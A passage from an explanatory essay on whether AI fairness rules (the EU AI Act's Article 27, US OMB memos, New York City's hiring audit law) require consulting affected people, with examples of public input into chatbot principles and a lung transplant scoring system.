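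The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists what the assessment must contain, and nothing on the list requires the bank to talk to the people its system is likely to affect. The bank must describe how, when and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, the specific risks to them, and its arrangements for human oversight. It must also plan what to do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints, and then notify a regulator of the assessment's results.

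The idea appears only in the Act's preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties of its own. According to the European Commission's *Recital 96* page, organisations "could involve relevant stakeholders", including representatives of affected groups, where appropriate. The Act also encourages stakeholder participation in design, but only through voluntary codes of conduct. Europe's data protection law goes slightly further. When an organisation assesses a risky use of personal data, it must seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate", which gives it wide discretion not to ask.

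The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) calls stakeholder engagement essential to these assessments. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) argues that they should include deliberation with affected groups and a record of the discussions and decisions. The law doesn't oblige a bank to follow these recommendations.

There is also evidence that organisations need the help. For *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA) interviewed developers, sellers and users of high-risk AI systems. Many didn't know how to assess or reduce risks to people's rights systematically. Affected people could tell them about harms they hadn't thought of, although the organisations would still need lawyers to say which rights those harms infringe.

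Timing also weakens the assessment as a route for public input. The organisation that uses the system must carry out the assessment shortly before first use, after the developer has chosen the features and trained the model. In similar cases, a bank may rely on an existing assessment by the developer or someone else. One supplier could therefore give the same document to many banks without any of them consulting its own applicants.

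### A later start for the European rules

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for most high-risk uses, including lending, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028. One reason was a delay in the technical standards that companies need to show they comply. Only one of these, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

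Older systems get a further exemption. A lending model that a bank starts using before December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk rules until someone significantly changes its design. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make theirs comply. Models that have not been assessed could therefore make decisions about many Europeans for years.

The Omnibus did not change the list of contents in Article 27. It lets a bank reuse parts of its data protection assessment, which saves paperwork and might carry over the results of any consultation held for that assessment. It also permits more organisations to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, which removes an obstacle to measuring group fairness. But the new provision, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. Only developers of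 high-risk systems must examine their data for bias likely to lead to discrimination.

### American rules before and after 2025

No general federal law in the United States gives loan applicants a say in a bank's model. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has set rules for the government's own use of AI. The first set, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, came out in March 2024 under President Biden. For AI that affects people's rights, OMB told agencies to assess and reduce discrimination and to consult affected communities, including underserved ones.

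In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced the Biden memo. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) finds that the new memo kept most of the structure but gave bias and equity a lower priority. (Friedler contributed to the Biden memo, so she isn't a neutral judge of its legacy, although the paper's main finding is how much of it survived.) Agencies must still take feedback from end users and the public, but without the earlier emphasis on affected communities. An agency could meet that standard by asking its own caseworkers, who use the software, and inviting comments online, without ever speaking to the families whose benefits it has cut.

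The new memo covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. OMB requires agencies to test these systems before use and to assess their potential effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they were following the minimum practices, and must stop using any system that doesn't comply. However, small, short pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would obstruct critical operations if the agency publishes a summary of the reason.

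Friedler and Selbst value such memos because they turn broad principles into steps that officials can follow and superiors can check. Duties to consult need to be equally specific. An agency told only to "consult the public" can decide whom to ask, when, and whether to reply. A rule could instead require consultation with people who have lost benefits, held before the agency chooses a system, and a written answer to each of their main objections. Such a rule would be much harder to satisfy with an online comment form.

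### Testing for bias without asking anyone

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers using automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year. The auditor calculates the ratio of selection rates used in the four-fifths rule for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The law sets no pass mark and gives candidates no say in which groups or metrics the audit covers. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers. Employers there must tell workers about their use of AI but don't have to consult them.

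| Rule | Who must comply | Duty to test for bias | Duty to involve affected people |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules from December 2027 | Developers and some users of AI | Yes, for developers | No, only encouragement |
| US federal memo of 2024, now replaced | Federal agencies | Yes | Yes, affected communities |
| US federal memo of 2025 | Federal agencies | General testing and a civil rights assessment | End users and the public |
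| New York City hiring law | Employers | Yes, every year | No |

A duty to test for bias and a duty to consult reveal different problems. A bank that tests for bias may find that it approves women at 70% of the rate for men, even if no woman has complained. But somebody has already chosen to compare approval rates rather than repayment rates, and men and women rather than renters and homeowners. A bank that consults its applicants may learn that they object to its use of telephone ownership, which no standard audit would flag, but it could keep using that information anyway.

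Lawmakers find testing easier to require than consultation, because a regulator can check a number more easily than the quality of a discussion. They could link the two by having affected people choose some of the metrics that the auditor must report. In New York, for example, a panel of job seekers could add age or disability to the audit. The employer would still decide what to do about the results, but it would have to publish them even for measures it hadn't chosen.

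### Chatbots and agents

All these rules fit a system that makes one kind of decision. Most fairness research also concerns small models with fixed outcomes, such as approving or refusing a loan. But general-purpose models, which power chatbots and AI agents, answer almost any question and carry out many kinds of task.

If a bank uses such a model to approve or refuse loans, the old metrics still work, since an auditor can count approvals however the software makes its decisions. Open-ended use is harder to measure. Suppose two people with the same finances ask a chatbot whether they should apply for a mortgage. One gets encouragement and a list of lenders, and the other gets a paragraph about the dangers of debt. Researchers could send the same question many times under names associated with different groups and compare how often each group gets encouragement. They would first have to decide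 what counts as encouragement and whether it was good advice. They would also learn little about how the chatbot treats the same groups when they ask about an illness or a job.

An AI agent that searches for loans on customers' behalf may contact ten banks for one customer and three for another. Even if each bank treats its applicants fairly, the second customer could get a worse deal and never see the banks that the agent left out. An audit would have to cover the whole search as well as the final decision.

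Stakeholders are also harder to identify. Kallina and colleagues list this among the open research questions, asking how involvement should work when nobody knows how a model will be used, or when its supplier never meets the people affected. Elmqvist and colleagues had concluded that community processes can't realistically shape the training of the largest models. Some developers have nonetheless tried to collect public input on a larger scale.

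### Public input on how chatbots behave

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained one model on the principles that won broad support and another on its own list. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes and performed about as well in language and mathematics. The experiment showed that developers can build public input into a language model and measure the effect, a step most fairness studies leave out.

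When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had taken one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights. It didn't replace its commercial model with the public's version. Public input therefore reached a widely used product, though only as one principle among many. That principle's effect on the model's answers would be hard to isolate, because the other principles and the rest of the training shaped those answers too.

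In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to compare possible answers to contentious requests, then checked their preferences against its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. The company reported that people mostly agreed with the document, and it revised some passages where they didn't. This puts public input closer to the product than most academic studies do, but the revisions change people's experience only if the models follow them.

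In both cases the company framed the questions and decided which answers to adopt. The participants had no veto and could not insist on a principle the company disliked. They also spoke about how a chatbot should behave in general, and few of them can have directly experienced the particular harms a fairness rule should prevent.

### Rules that affected people helped to set

People's clearest successes in influencing deployed or proposed systems have often been refusals. Boston dropped its software for school start times after residents objected, and Māori speakers kept control of their language recordings. Working systems whose fairness rules came from the people they affect are much harder to find. WeBuildAI came close, but the food charity had not yet used the rule for real deliveries when the researchers published their results.

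The nearest case is a scoring system for lung transplants, which isn't a machine learning model but relies partly on statistical predictions of survival. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for allocating organs in the United States, began using it in March 2023. Patients get points for medical urgency, expected survival after a transplant, and features that make a match harder to find, among other things. The network first invited patients, donor families, doctors and members of the public to compare these goals in pairs, much as WeBuildAI's participants compared recipients. A committee then used the answers as one source of evidence when it set the weights.

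Within months, the network's monitoring showed that patients with blood group O were getting fewer transplants than before. They can receive lungs only from group O donors, whose lungs can go to patients of any blood group. In September 2023 the network changed the scoring to give group O patients more points. The people who compared the goals had no practical way to foresee the drop, because it depended on how the weights interacted once real donors and patients entered the system. A panel of loan applicants that chose a bank's fairness metric and then disbanded would miss the same kind of problem.
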